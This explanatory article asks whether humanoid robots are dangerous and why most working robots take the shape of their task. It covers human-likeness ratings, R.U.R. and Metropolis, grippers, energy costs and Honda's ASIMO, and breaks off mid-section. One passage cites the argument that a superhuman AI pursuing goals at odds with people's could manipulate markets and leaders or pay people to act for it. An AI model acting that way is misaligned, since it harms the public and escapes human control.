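# Whether human-like robots are a danger, and why most robots do not look human

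## What makes a robot human-like, and what people fear about it

A humanoid robot has roughly the body plan of a person, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Humanoids are common in films about robots and in newspaper pictures beside articles on artificial intelligence (AI), but rare among the robots that do everyday work. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, typically single-purpose machines that paint cars or assemble circuit boards. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, though one projection for 2026 is around 82,000. Hardly any of the robots common outside factories have a head. They are vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and the warehouse machines that sort goods and move pallets.

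The best-known humanoid is probably ASIMO, which the Japanese carmaker Honda presented in 2000. It walked on two legs, was about as tall as an eight-year-old, and had a white body, a dark visor for a face and a pack on its back. People who worry about robots tend to picture something like ASIMO, or a more menacing version of it, rather than the robot arms that paint cars.

### Robots, humanoids and androids

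Definitions of "robot" vary, but a useful one is a machine that moves itself or other objects under the direction of a computer program, with some independence from a human operator. Factory welding arms and self-driving taxis qualify. A chatbot does not, because it has no moving parts, and neither does an excavator that a driver controls from the cab. Most robots are task-specific, meaning their designers shaped the body for one job or a few related jobs.

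"Humanoid" describes a robot's shape, but a humanoid robot doesn't need legs. The psychological study *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* treats Robovie, a Japanese research robot, as a humanoid although it rolls on two driving wheels and its arms have no hands. It has a head with two eyes and a microphone that looks like a mouth.

An android is a humanoid meant to pass for a person, with skin, hair and facial expressions. Actroid-F, made by the company Kokoro, has the proportions, features and hair of a woman. According to *How the Realism of Robot Is Needed for Individuals With Autism Spectrum*, it has 12 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), seven of them in the face, which leaves five for the rest of the body. So an android can look far more like a person than ASIMO did but do much less.

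The word "humanoid" has recently gained a second meaning. Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Responsible Humanoids* that most roboticists still use it for a form and the engineering problems that come with it, such as walking and grasping, while the wider public now associates it with the promise of a general-purpose robot that can do more or less any job. They attribute the change to real technical progress, media portrayals and the stories companies tell investors.

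General purpose is easy to confuse with general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains. A chess program lacks this ability because it has only one trained skill. Some definitions are stricter. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reserves "general AI" for a system that would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task. Both definitions describe what a system can work out, whatever body it has, if any. Whether a human-like body helps a machine achieve general intelligence is disputed.

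### Degrees of human-likeness

Robots range from welding arms to androids, and psychologists have tried to measure how human-like they look. *What is Human-like?* (Phillips, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ABOT (Anthropomorphic roBOT) database, a collection of robot photographs with a score for each. As the journalist Paul Marks described in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the researchers gathered photographs of 200 robots and had 98 people on a crowdsourcing site rate how human-like each one looked. More than 1,000 people then marked which of 18 physical features each robot had. The team used both sets of answers to derive a formula that converts a robot's features into a score, from 0 for "not at all human-like" to 100 for a robot nobody could tell from a person. A robot with a head, a face, a nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises the score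 to 30.1.

The features fall into four groups, which the team found with principal component analysis, a statistical technique that bundles together features that tend to occur together:

- surface: skin, hair, nose, eyebrows, eyelashes, clothing and signs of gender;
- body and limbs: torso, arms, legs, hands and fingers;
- face: head, face, eyes and mouth;
- means of movement: wheels and treads.

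The nose is on the surface list, presumably because robots with noses tend to be the ones with skin and hair. The movement group is also odd, since people have neither wheels nor treads. Bertram Malle, one of the four researchers, described the work in a seminar later that year, and the abstract in Robohub's *Bertram F. Malle* (2018) lists only body, face and surface. He argued there that a single scale from low to high hides too much, because two robots can be human-like in quite different ways.

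The single scale is still convenient for ranking machines. In the table, the scores for HSR and Nadine come from *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), and the rest come from Communications of the ACM.

| Robot | Body | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jibo | tabletop assistant without limbs | 1.4 |
| HSR (Toyota) | household robot on wheels, with one arm | 9.85 |
| Pepper | humanoid on wheels | 42.2 |
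| Nao | doll-sized humanoid on two legs | 45.9 |
| Erica | android | 89.6 |
| Geminoid | android copy of its maker, Hiroshi Ishiguro | 92.6 |
| Nadine | android | 96.95 |

A factory arm belongs near the bottom, close to Toyota's HSR, because the arm itself is about the only human feature it has. Experimenters use such arms as the opposite of a humanoid. *Feeling with a robot* used an industrial arm called Panda as the "technical" design and Pepper as the human-like one. Pepper is a humanoid on wheels, and the wheels seem to lower its score surprisingly little. Nao has legs and scores less than four points higher, though the two robots differ in other ways as well. ASIMO had much the same features as Nao (torso, arms, legs, hands and a head, but no skin, hair or eyebrows), so it probably belongs in the same middle region. The androids at the top differ from these robots mostly on the surface.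 Zhao attributed the middling scores of Nao and Pepper to their lack of skin and of finer details such as lashes and brows.

The order in which the database ranks the robots seems reliable. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023) asked 82 new people to rate 15 of its robots. Their scores were higher, averaging about 40 compared with 27 in the database, but the two sets of scores rose and fell together almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum). None of the 15 robots scored much above 50 in the database, so the test does not show whether the scores for androids are reliable.

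The meaning of the score is less clear. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist then at the University of Plymouth, complained to Communications of the ACM that the raters saw only still photographs on a white background, with no clue to size. Rodolphe Gelin of SoftBank Robotics, the company behind Nao and Pepper, objected that hair and eyebrows are marks of an android and that his company did not want to make robots people might mistake for humans. *Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception* (2025) applied the ABOT formula to three on-screen characters. A raccoon scored 48.07, above Nao, and a banana scored 9.03, just below Toyota's household robot. The formula counts features, and a raccoon has a head, eyes and a mouth. Lemaignan and colleagues stress that human-likeness in this sense is independent of a robot's functions.

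*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) separates the human qualities that a developer designs into a robot (anthropomimesis) from those that a user perceives in it (anthropomorphism). "Anthropomorphism" is also used more broadly to mean attributing intention, feeling or understanding to a thing that may have none. People can do this with a vacuum cleaner, and they are more likely to do it with a machine that has a face and two arms.

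### Where the image came from

Writers imagined human-shaped robots decades before engineers could build them. In 1920 the Czech playwright Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.*, named after the company in the play, Rossum's Universal Robots. His brother Josef suggested the word "robot", which comes from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, businessmen manufacture artificial workers, hoping that they will work better than people and free everyone from toil. Governments take an interest in the robots as soldiers. In the end the robots revolt, kill their makers and bring down human civilisation. The play was an international success and had been translated into thirty languages by 1923.

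Čapek's robots are androids in the terms above, not metal men, and they are so convincing that a visitor to the factory refuses to believe that the secretary she has just met is one. Lemaignan and colleagues point out that the play contains no other kind of robot, not even a robot dog. Čapek was a satirist writing about labour, so his machines had to stand for workers, and actors had to play them. These reasons for a human shape are unrelated to which body is best for factory work.

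Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) added the fear of a machine that passes for a person. In the film, an inventor builds a metal figure in the shape of a woman and gives it the face of Maria, whom the city's workers trust because she speaks up for them. The copy uses that trust to lead them into a riot that nearly destroys their homes. Unlike the robots of *R.U.R.*, which are dangerous because they are strong, capable and numerous, the false Maria is dangerous on her own because the workers cannot tell that she is a machine.

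News editors have kept the older image in use. The Future of Life Institute describes a familiar type of article that warns that robots may rise up against mankind and shows an evil-looking robot with a weapon. It adds that researchers who worry about AI do not have that scenario in mind.

### Three questions inside one fear

The robots of *R.U.R.* can do human work, think more or less as people do, and kill. Because one body does all of this on the stage, it is natural to attribute these abilities to the body. People make a similar inference about real robots. In *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, an experiment with 300 participants and the 251 robots then in ABOT, people attributed more of a mind to robots that looked more human, based on a picture alone. For real robots, the fear involves three questions that require different evidence.

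One question is whether the human form suits the work. Lemaignan and colleagues summarise the argument that, because people built their workplaces for human bodies, a human-shaped robot should be the most efficient replacement for a human worker. They are sceptical, and note that humanoids have few established uses so far. This is an engineering question, which one can test by putting a humanoid and a task-specific machine on the same job and comparing speed, cost and breakdowns.

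Some supporters of humanoids see the human form as a step towards general intelligence. They argue that AI has so far learned from text and images, and that robots acting in the physical world will bring the next stage. Comparing warehouse machines does little to settle this, because the issue is how learning works and what it needs. *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, a study of how people respond to an android, notes that "resembling a human" can mean likeness of body or likeness of mind. A human-like body does not guarantee a human-like mind, since a humanoid can run through a fixed program like any other machine. Rachman and colleagues describe the newer, more versatile AI robots as unreliable whether the body is a cart, a factory arm or a humanoid.

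The word "danger" covers two separate worries. A heavy machine can hurt someone standing next to it. An AI system can also do harm by pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, and the Future of Life Institute argues that a superhuman intelligence of this kind "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection", since it could manipulate financial markets and political leaders or pay people to act for it. This argument is about a system far more capable than people, and nobody can test it on the robots now in factories. It also doesn't rule out that a human shape adds risks, for instance by winning trust the machine has not earned, as the false Maria did.

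Agility Robotics, an American company, makes a humanoid robot for handling bins. Lemaignan and colleagues single the company out as one of the few with a specific use for such a machine. If the robot did this work well and cheaply, the human form would suit at least that job, but its success wouldn't be evidence of progress toward general intelligence, because moving bins is one trained skill. Its safety around people would depend on how much it weighs, how it behaves when it loses its balance, and what its software does when a person steps in front of it.

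## Why working robots took the shape of their task

In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), connected a mechanical arm and hand to a computer and got it to pick up and stack blocks. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, supervised his thesis, *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (1961). Ernst's hand was a research project, but in the same year General Motors put the first industrial robot to work at a car-parts plant in New Jersey. The robot, called Unimate, did not look human.

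Unimate's job was to unload a die-casting press, a machine that forms parts from molten metal. Weber (2011), in *Happy 'Big 5-0' Robot!*, compares the robot to a tank's gun turret on top of a rectangular box. Its 4,000-pound (1.8-tonne) telescoping arm dropped red-hot door handles and gearshift knobs into pools of cooling liquid. Inventors Digest reports that the arm could reach 7 feet (2.1 m) and was precise to 0.05 inches (1.3 mm). The robot cost $25,000, took about an hour to program and ran nearly around the clock for more than ten years.

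A robot arm that slides in and out can pull a part straight out of a press with a single joint, while a human arm has to turn at the shoulder, elbow and wrist together. Asada points out in *Introduction to Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, that no living creature has a sliding joint in its limbs. Engineers copying the human body would therefore have ruled out the sliding joint, the simplest solution for this task.

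### From the job to the body

According to Scheinman and McCarthy in *Mechanisms and Actuation*, a handbook chapter on robot design, early makers built robots with general movement abilities because they expected the most versatile machine to find the largest market. This versatility raised prices and reduced performance, and designers began working from a specific set of tasks instead.

Design starts with the places the tool has to reach. A rigid object can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so an arm needs at least six joints to put a tool at any position and angle within its reach. The human arm has seven, not counting the hand, but many jobs need fewer than six. Driving screws straight down takes three. A welding torch works the same however far it turns about its own axis, so five joints are enough in principle. A machine that crawls through pipes may need more than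 six, because it has to control the shape of its whole body as well as the position of the tool.

Scheinman and McCarthy note that adding spare joints generally makes an arm slower, weaker and less accurate. The joints nearer the base have to carry the weight of each motor, and a small error at one joint adds to the errors at the others.

Payload, reach and speed determine the size of the motors. Holding a 10 kg load at the end of a horizontal arm 1 m long takes a turning force of about 98 newton-metres at the shoulder, and twice that if the arm is 2 m long. Length matters even more when the arm swings the load, because doubling it quadruples the turning force needed for the same angular acceleration. Most modern industrial arms also far outweigh their loads, so most of the power goes into moving the arm itself. Designers therefore usually shorten the reach if they can place the robot closer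 to the work.

How precisely a robot must move depends on its job. Precision is usually measured by repeatability, the radius of the sphere within which the tool ends up when the robot repeats a movement. Scheinman and McCarthy give 1 to 2 mm as typical for large spot-welding robots and 0.005 mm for the most precise positioning machines, a level of precision not worth paying for in a robot that sprays paint.

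If the machine has to travel, the surface matters as well. Wheels suit a flat floor and fail at steps, and the reason is simple geometry. To push a wheel of radius r over a step of height h, someone has to apply a horizontal force F at the axle of

F = W × √(h(2r − h)) / (r − h)

where W is the weight on the wheel. At a step half as high as the radius, the force is already 1.7 times the weight. As the step approaches the full radius, the force grows without limit. A stair is about 17 cm high, so even in theory a wheel would have to be more than 34 cm across to roll up it.

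The designer also has to plan for failures. Scheinman and McCarthy list sheared gear teeth, bent links and cut cables as the usual results of a collision. Where a crash would be costly, they recommend padding or clutches that slip under overload. For a machine that moves around, a power failure is just as important. A machine has static stability if it stays upright without power or correction. It does so as long as a vertical line through its centre of mass meets the ground inside the area enclosed by its wheels or feet.

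A robot tips over when it tilts past the angle whose tangent is b/h, where h is the height of its centre of mass and b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the support. A low cart with both distances at 30 cm tips at 45°. An adult-sized humanoid might have its centre of mass 90 cm up and 12 cm behind its toes, so it tips forward at less than 8°. This holds only if its joints lock when the power fails, because otherwise its knees fold.

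### Four machines

A robot that welds car bodies has to bring a heavy tool to the same points on every car, some of them inside the door openings, to within a millimetre or two. A conveyor brings the cars, so the robot can stay in place. It is therefore built as a long arm with about six joints and a heavy base fixed to the floor. Hackaday's *What's The Deal With Humanoid Robots?* asks why anyone would build a human-shaped robot to climb into the car when such an arm can get the tool there in a fraction of a second. A human-shaped robot could walk to another workstation, but a car factory rarely needs that, and any sway in the robot's legs or flexible waist would move the tip of the tool.

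The disc-shaped vacuum cleaner has almost the opposite requirements. It carries only dust, a few centimetres of error do no harm, and the difficult part is getting under furniture. So its body is low enough to fit there and round enough to turn on the spot without catching a corner. A human-shaped cleaner would have to kneel and reach under the sofa with a nozzle, but it could climb stairs and pick things up off the floor. One owner of several Roombas complained in a comment under the Hackaday article that a single sock "derails everything", and that the household needs more than one Roomba because they can't use stairs.

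In some large warehouses, flat carts drive under free-standing shelves, lift them slightly and carry them to a person who picks out the goods. Each cart moves several hundred kilograms over long distances on a smooth floor. A low platform on wheels suits this work because the weight sits directly above its base, and it has no arms because it doesn't need to grasp anything. A humanoid could carry only a small part of that load and would have to balance while doing so, but it might be able to take the goods off the shelf, which people do now.

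Robots for keyhole surgery have the least room. The instrument is a thin shaft that enters the patient through a small cut and must pivot at that point to avoid tearing the wound. The shaft can tilt in two directions, slide in and out, and turn about its own axis. These are four of the six ways an object can move, and a tiny wrist at the tip restores the other two. The surgeon controls the instruments from a console, and the software can scale down the surgeon's hand movements and filter out tremor. Human-sized hands on the robot would not fit through the cut, and the surgeon already provides human hands at the console, along with the judgement about where to cut. The possibility of failure also strongly influences the design, since the arms must hold still if the power goes and staff must be able to withdraw the instruments by hand.

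### Why grippers have two fingers

The tool at the end of a robot arm, such as a welding gun, a paint nozzle or a drill, is called its end effector. Factories have hardly used end effectors that copy the human hand, although the hand is the obvious model for a robot that has to pick things up and engineers have been building copies of it for decades.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built humanoids at MIT and later sold thousands of factory robots, traces the history of robot hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. His present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in his argument about humanoids, though the history doesn't depend on it. Engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, two straight fingers that move together and apart, in the mid-1960s, and it is still the dominant robot hand. The German manufacturer Schunk alone sells more than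 1,000 varieties. Brooks compares the grippers he used at Stanford in the 1970s with those his company sold forty years later and finds only one difference, a camera in the newer ones.

The design has lasted because it makes grasping simple. One motor can drive both jaws. As they close, they push the object to the middle, so the robot can locate it without a sense of touch. Friction then keeps the object from slipping. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, two jaws pressing with 10 newtons each can hold an object of 1 kg.

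A hand with jointed fingers can have more joints to drive and coordinate than the arm that carries it. The Salisbury hand, a well-known research design, has three fingers with three joints each, and Scheinman and McCarthy show it mounted on a PUMA, a common industrial arm with six joints. The hand's motors were too bulky to fit in the fingers, so they sat outside the hand and pulled on the joints through cables. Brooks judges that nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use, and that no human-like hand has shown much dexterity beyond the task in its demonstration video.

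The other common end effector, the suction cup, has no counterpart in the human body. In factories with compressed air, a Venturi ejector sends the air through a narrow passage, and the fast stream draws air out of the cup. The holding force is the pressure difference multiplied by the area of the cup. A cup 5 cm across with half an atmosphere of suction can hold about 100 newtons, the weight of a 10 kg parcel, although engineers allow a wide margin for leaks and sudden movements. The cup needs to touch only one side of an object, so it can lift a box out of a tightly packed row where two fingers would not fit.

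Suction needs a surface that seals, which a shoe or a bunch of keys doesn't offer. Brooks describes how the soft packaging in which companies ship goods to people's homes and the suction cups that lift it changed to suit each other, until suction became the fastest and easiest way to grab such a package. Once the shoe and the keys are in bags, the robot has only one kind of surface to deal with, so nobody has to solve the harder problem of making a human-like hand that can grasp them directly.

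### What it costs to walk

Engineers compare ways of moving by their cost of transport, the energy a machine uses per unit of weight and distance:

cost of transport = E / (mgd) = P / (mgv)

Here E is the energy used, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), d the distance, P the power and v the speed. The units cancel out. A value of 1 means that moving the machine one metre along a level floor takes as much energy as lifting it one metre.

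One way to count the energy includes everything drawn from the battery or food, and the other includes only the mechanical work done by the motors or muscles. The second figure is always lower, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, so only figures in the same column of the table below are comparable.

| Machine or person | Mechanical work only | All energy |
|---|---|---|
| Freight train | 0.003 | – |
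| Cyclist | 0.01 | – |
| Car at constant speed | 0.015 | – |
| Four-legged robot rolling on powered wheels | 0.1 | – |
| Person walking | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Cornell walker | 0.055 | 0.2 |
| X2-N, a recent humanoid, walking | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| ASIMO | 1.6 (estimate) | 3.2 |

The figure for the rolling robot comes from *Keep Rollin'* (2018), and the figure for the recent humanoid comes from *X2-N* (2026). Collins, Ruina and colleagues give the figures for the vehicles, the person and ASIMO in *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004). They calculated ASIMO's 3.2 from its weight, its battery capacity and a reported half-hour of walking at 1.6 km/h. This is a rough estimate, because their stated inputs give a value closer to 3.4 and the method assumes that the walk drained the battery completely. It still implies that ASIMO uses about 16 times as much energy as a person of the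 same weight.

Legs account for only part of that gap. ASIMO's designers controlled every joint at all times to keep it balanced and moving smoothly, and Collins and colleagues suspect that its motors wasted much of their energy by alternately doing work and absorbing it. Their own design started from toys that walk down a gentle slope without a motor. The toys' legs swing like pendulums, and gravity replaces the energy lost each time a foot hits the ground. The team's robot at Cornell University replaced that energy with a small motor instead, which stored energy in a spring that pushed off at the ankle. The robot weighed 12.7 kg and used 11 watts, which gives a figure of 0.2 at 0.44 m/s, the same as a person.

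The supplement to *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (2005), the published version of this work, describes the Cornell robot's limits. The robot could only walk forward, and could not stop, turn or carry anything. When best tuned, it got going in about 30% of attempts, and on average one part broke per day of testing. Two sister robots, built at Delft and MIT, used more energy than ASIMO for their weight and the distance they walked, with total costs of transport of 5.3 and 10.5. The Delft robot lost energy in reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot carried a powerful computer on a light, slow body. Two legs can therefore be as economical as a person's, but of these three robots only Cornell's achieved this.

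Comparing legs with wheels on the same robot is fairer to legs than comparing a humanoid with a train. *Keep Rollin'* reports that its four-legged robot used 83% less mechanical energy to cover the same distance on wheels than when walking. In *WaveForward* (2026), a commercial four-legged robot covered the same campus route twice, using 91 watt-hours on its feet and 41 on casters. Part of the saving came from coasting down a hill on the casters, but the robot also used much less energy on the uphill parts. Wheels use less energy because they carry the weight without lifting and lowering it, and because they don't strike the floor at every step.

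This comparison uses two 50 kg machines, one wheeled and one legged, that each have to cover 10 km of level floor in an eight-hour shift. The energy each needs is its cost of transport multiplied by mgd, which is 50 × 9.81 × 10,000, or 4.9 million joules (about 1,360 watt-hours). For the wheeled machine, the 0.1 from *Keep Rollin'* becomes a total cost of transport of 0.2, assuming that half of the battery's energy reaches the wheels. This favors the legged machine, because an ordinary cart needs less energy. The last column assumes that a battery stores 150 watt-hours per kilogram.

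| 50 kg machine | Cost of transport | Energy for 10 km | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| On wheels | 0.2 | 270 Wh | 2 kg |
| On legs, as efficient as X2-N | 1.0 | 1,360 Wh | 9 kg |
| On legs, as efficient as ASIMO | 3.2 | 4,360 Wh | 29 kg |

The battery matters more than the electricity, which is cheap in every case. In the ASIMO-like machine, the battery would make up more than half of the total mass unless the robot stopped to recharge several times a shift.

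Standing still also uses energy if motors have to hold the legs in position. At 0.6 m/s, the walking speed in the X2-N test, 10 km takes 4.6 of 8 hours and leaves 3.4 hours of waiting. *Cellular-enabled Collaborative Robots Planning and Operations for Search-and-Rescue Scenarios* (2024) gives an idle power of 80 watts for a four-legged robot and 0.29 watts for a small wheeled one. The two machines differ in much more than their legs, so the ratio is not a fair measure of the energy needed to stand. But at 80 watts, waiting alone would use about 270 watt-hours, as much as the wheeled machine needs for the whole 10 km.

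### The next job, and the stairs

A task-specific body is a disadvantage when the task changes. A factory that stops making cars has little use for its welding robots, and a robot vacuum cleaner cannot load a dishwasher. Stairs, door handles and screwdrivers are made for people, and a human-shaped machine could in principle use all of them as they are. This is the core of the business case for today's humanoids. Hackaday is sceptical of humanoids but grants that this matters in the home, where no wheeled vacuum cleaner can yet handle stairs or doors.

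When the job changes, the owner of a robot arm can often keep the arm and replace only the end effector and the program. Paredis and Khosla (1993), in *Kinematic Design of Serial Link Manipulators from Task Specifications*, worked with a kit of links and joints that users could reassemble into a new arm for each task. Users of such a kit need to know which arrangement best suits the task. Paredis and Khosla found an exact solution for arms with two joints that move in a plane, but exact solutions were impractical for more complicated arms.

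A robot needs more than plain wheels to climb stairs, but it doesn't necessarily need a human body. *SWheg* (2022) tested robots that can switch between wheels and legs on an outdoor course of grass, pebbles, flat ground and stairs. Wheels alone failed at the steps. The four-legged version finished in 65.6 seconds and used 896 joules on legs alone, but took 41.3 seconds and used 666 joules when it could switch. The six-legged version also saved time by switching, but only about 3% of the energy. A human shape doesn't guarantee that a robot can get through a door, either. In the University of Manchester's *The future belongs to legless robots* (2017), the robotics lecturer Simon Watson said that the most advanced humanoids of the time could only just open a door without falling over.

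More often, people change the workplace to suit the robot. Examples include soft packaging and shelves that warehouse carts can drive under. Ramps replace steps, lifts replace staircases, and motors open doors. Factories made this kind of change long before they had robots, using conveyor belts to bring work to fixed machines.

Whether it is worth altering a building to suit a robot depends mostly on how often the robot does the job. Suppose a ramp costs $5,000 and saves $1 each time a cart uses it. It pays for itself in five days in a warehouse with 1,000 trips a day, but takes almost fourteen years in a house with one trip a day. Sometimes alteration isn't practical. A courier has no right to alter the buildings it delivers to, nobody knows in advance which obstacles an earthquake will leave, and a ship may have no room for a ramp beside the ladder.

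Homes are difficult for robots for several of these reasons. They involve hundreds of small jobs, and only a few, such as vacuuming and washing dishes, are frequent enough to justify a dedicated machine. The rest would need a versatile robot, though not necessarily one with legs. In a flat without stairs, a robot with a wheeled base and one or two arms could reach the same cupboards as a legged one, and it would stay upright if its battery ran out.

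## What Honda's ASIMO was built for

Ichiro Kato, an engineer at Waseda University in Tokyo, was already arguing in the 1970s, before any robot could climb a staircase, that homes and offices call for a human-shaped robot. Shigeki Sugano, who worked for him, explains in Red Hat's podcast episode *Robot as Humanoid* that Kato's laboratory wanted a universal robot instead of one built for a single task. The laboratory expected a human shape to suit such a robot best because it would work in places made for people. Kato also believed that people would communicate more easily with a machine that reminded them of other people.

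*Pouch-Type Artificial Muscle (1970)*, a web page about his early work, quotes a 1988 interview in which he said that factory robots could have any shape and that only the "personal robot", which would have to live among people, needed a human form.

Four Waseda laboratories started the WABOT project in 1970 and three years later completed WABOT-1, the first full-sized humanoid robot. According to Waseda University's *WABOT*, it could walk, grip and carry objects using touch sensors, measure distances to objects, and hold a simple conversation in Japanese. The university credits it with the mental faculty of an eighteen-month-old child. This seems generous, since a toddler keeps learning new words and games, while WABOT-1 had only the abilities its builders gave it.

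Its successor, WABOT-2 (1984), could read sheet music, play an electronic organ and accompany a singer. The university called it a "specialist robot", so the project had moved away from versatility. A computer can play an electronic organ through a cable, but WABOT-2 was built to study fingers and eyes, and the organ was a demanding test of both.

### From a pair of legs to ASIMO

Honda started from much the same argument in 1986, but with a product in mind. In *Development of Humanoid Robot*, Yoshino (2000) describes the work as research on a consumer robot, the next commodity after the car. Hirai, a managing director of Honda's research company, recalls in *The Honda humanoid robot* (1999) that the first plan was for a wheeled robot with two arms and a video camera, which would have been convenient for research on recognition and judgement. The engineers gave up the wheels because a household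 robot would have to get around furniture and go up and down stairs.

Honda's team began by studying how people walk, immobilising joints to find out which ones mattered. People could not climb stairs with fixed knees, and with fixed ankles they balanced less well and found it hard even to stand still with their eyes closed. Toes made no difference to walking, so Honda's robots got hips, knees and ankles but no toe joints. The team also measured the impact on the foot, which rose from about 1.3 times body weight at a stroll to 1.8 times at 8 km/h.

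The first machine, E0, was little more than a pair of legs. Honda's *History of Robotics Development* records that it walked in a straight line and took 15 seconds per step. Honda built more pairs of legs until 1993, when it added a torso and arms. This robot, P1, was over 1.9 m tall and needed an external computer and power supply. P2 carried both on board, and when Honda released a video of it in December 1996, it surprised robotics researchers around the world.

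P2 weighed 210 kg, drew 2,750 watts when walking and drained a 20 kg battery in 15 minutes. Hirai considered it too big and heavy to work beside people, and he expected a smaller robot to intimidate them less. Honda (2000) said in ASIMO's launch announcement that a height of 120 cm was best for reaching light switches and doorknobs and for working at tables. But Hirai had pointed out the year before that shorter legs make stairs harder. The last version, described in Honda's *About ASIMO*, was slightly taller.

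| Robot | Height | Weight | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (1996) | 182 cm | 210 kg | battery and computers on board |
| P3 (1997) | 160 cm | 130 kg | small computers near the joints, which cut 650 wires to 30 |
| ASIMO (2000) | 120 cm | 43 kg | smoother turns, portable controller |
| ASIMO (2011) | 130 cm | 48 kg | runs at 9 km/h, controls each finger separately |

### How ASIMO walked

E0 was slow because it used static walking, which always keeps the centre of gravity above the sole of a foot. People use dynamic walking, in which the centre of gravity moves beyond the sole for part of each step and the next foot lands in time to prevent a fall. Honda achieved this with E2, at 1.2 km/h. A robot that walks this way is not statically stable, so its designers need another way to calculate whether it will tip over.

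They used the zero-moment point. Gravity pulls the robot straight down. When its body accelerates forward, inertia also pushes it backward, as it does a standing passenger when a train pulls away. The line along which gravity and inertia act together meets the ground at the zero-moment point, where their tipping effects cancel. If the whole mass sits at one point at a constant height h, the position of the zero-moment point is

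ZMP = x − (h/g) × a

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, a its forward acceleration and g the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 1 m and a = 1 m/s², the zero-moment point lies 10 cm behind the centre of mass. A robot can therefore lean out past its toes for a moment and still not topple, provided it accelerates enough to keep the zero-moment point under its sole.

Walking then becomes a planning problem:

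1. The software plans the footsteps. With P2, an operator clicked on a destination on a screen, and the computer worked out the steps needed to get there.
2. It decides where the zero-moment point should be at each instant: under the standing foot, and then moving across to the other foot as that one takes the weight.
3. It calculates a path for the body that puts the zero-moment point there, and from this the angle of every joint. The body has to start moving early, since its weight must be over the left foot before the right foot can lift. ASIMO's software also shifted the weight ahead of a turn, which allowed it to change direction smoothly.
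4. The motors follow these angles while force sensors in the feet measure how the ground is actually pushing back, and sensors in the torso measure its tilt.
5. The software corrects the difference between the plan and the measurements.

The correction compares two points on the ground, the planned zero-moment point and the centre of pressure, where the ground's push on the feet is actually centred. The robot is balanced when the points coincide. Otherwise, it experiences a tipping moment equal to the distance between them multiplied by the vertical force. For a robot of P2's weight, a 2 cm error produces about 41 newton-metres.

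Honda describes three ways P2 dealt with this, all modelled on what people do when they are about to fall. If its toes came down on a stone, the robot lifted them slightly, which moved the centre of pressure back to its planned position. If it began to tilt forward, it pressed its toes down. Pressing the toes down can't correct a large tilt, because the centre of pressure can't move beyond the edge of the sole, so for large tilts the software accelerated the upper body forward, in the direction of the fall. The planned zero-moment point then moved behind the centre of pressure, and the resulting moment pushed the robot upright again. Since this left the body ahead of its feet, the software also lengthened the next step.

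### Bent knees and familiar floors

ASIMO walked with its knees bent. The planning method encourages this because the formula above is simple only if the centre of mass stays at a constant height. A person's centre of mass rises as the body passes over a straight leg. To keep its hips level, a robot has to bend that leg in the middle of the step.

Bent knees also let a robot lengthen or shorten its legs to make corrections. If the thigh and the shin each have length l and the knee bends by an angle θ, the distance from hip to ankle is 2l × cos(θ/2). Near θ = 0 this distance hardly changes with the angle, so a knee motor on a straight leg can barely raise or lower the hip, however fast it turns. A straight leg also cannot get longer to reach a floor that is lower than expected.

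The disadvantage of bent knees is that the motors have to hold them all the time. On a robot of ASIMO's original weight, with thighs and shins of 25 cm and the knee bent by 40°, standing on one leg takes about 36 newton-metres of torque at the knee. A person standing on a straight leg carries most of this load through the bones. The motors' constant effort probably contributed to ASIMO's high energy use.

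The method worked best on ground the operators knew beforehand, because the footsteps were planned for a floor in a particular place. The robot could use its sensors to adjust to a small irregularity, such as a stone or an uneven tile, but not to a missing step. Hirai's requirements for P2 included ordinary staircases and a "known slope" of about 10 percent. He wanted the robot to work automatically in known surroundings and with an operator's help in unknown ones. In 2004, Honda announced that ASIMO could walk to a destination without stopping, but the robot still relied on a map supplied to it, which it compared with readings from a floor sensor.

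In December 2006 ASIMO fell on a staircase during a public demonstration. It stumbled and landed on its back, and technicians quickly put a screen around it, according to TechPowerUp's *Honda Asimo injured in filming* (2006). Gizmodo's *Honda ASIMO Vs. Slippery Stairs* reports that the robot's visor shattered on the stage. A month later ASIMO ran and climbed stairs without trouble at a trade show, as described in Engadget's *Asimo's North American trade show debut* (2007).

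Stairs leave this way of walking very little margin for error. If a foot lands half over the edge of a step, the robot has only half a sole to push with, and any longer step it takes to recover its balance has to end on another tread. Still, one fall is weak evidence of how often ASIMO fell, and a staircase on a stage is hardly unfamiliar ground.

### What it did by itself

ASIMO balanced automatically from the beginning, but an operator largely decided where it went and what it did there. At the launch in 2000, someone steered it from a workstation or a portable controller and pressed buttons for gestures and hand movements. P2 had needed even more help with its hands. To tighten a bolt, it copied the movements of a "master arm" that the operator moved while watching through the robot's cameras and feeling the bolt's resistance. This was full teleoperation, whereas ASIMO's operators gave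 it commands and its software worked out how to place its feet.

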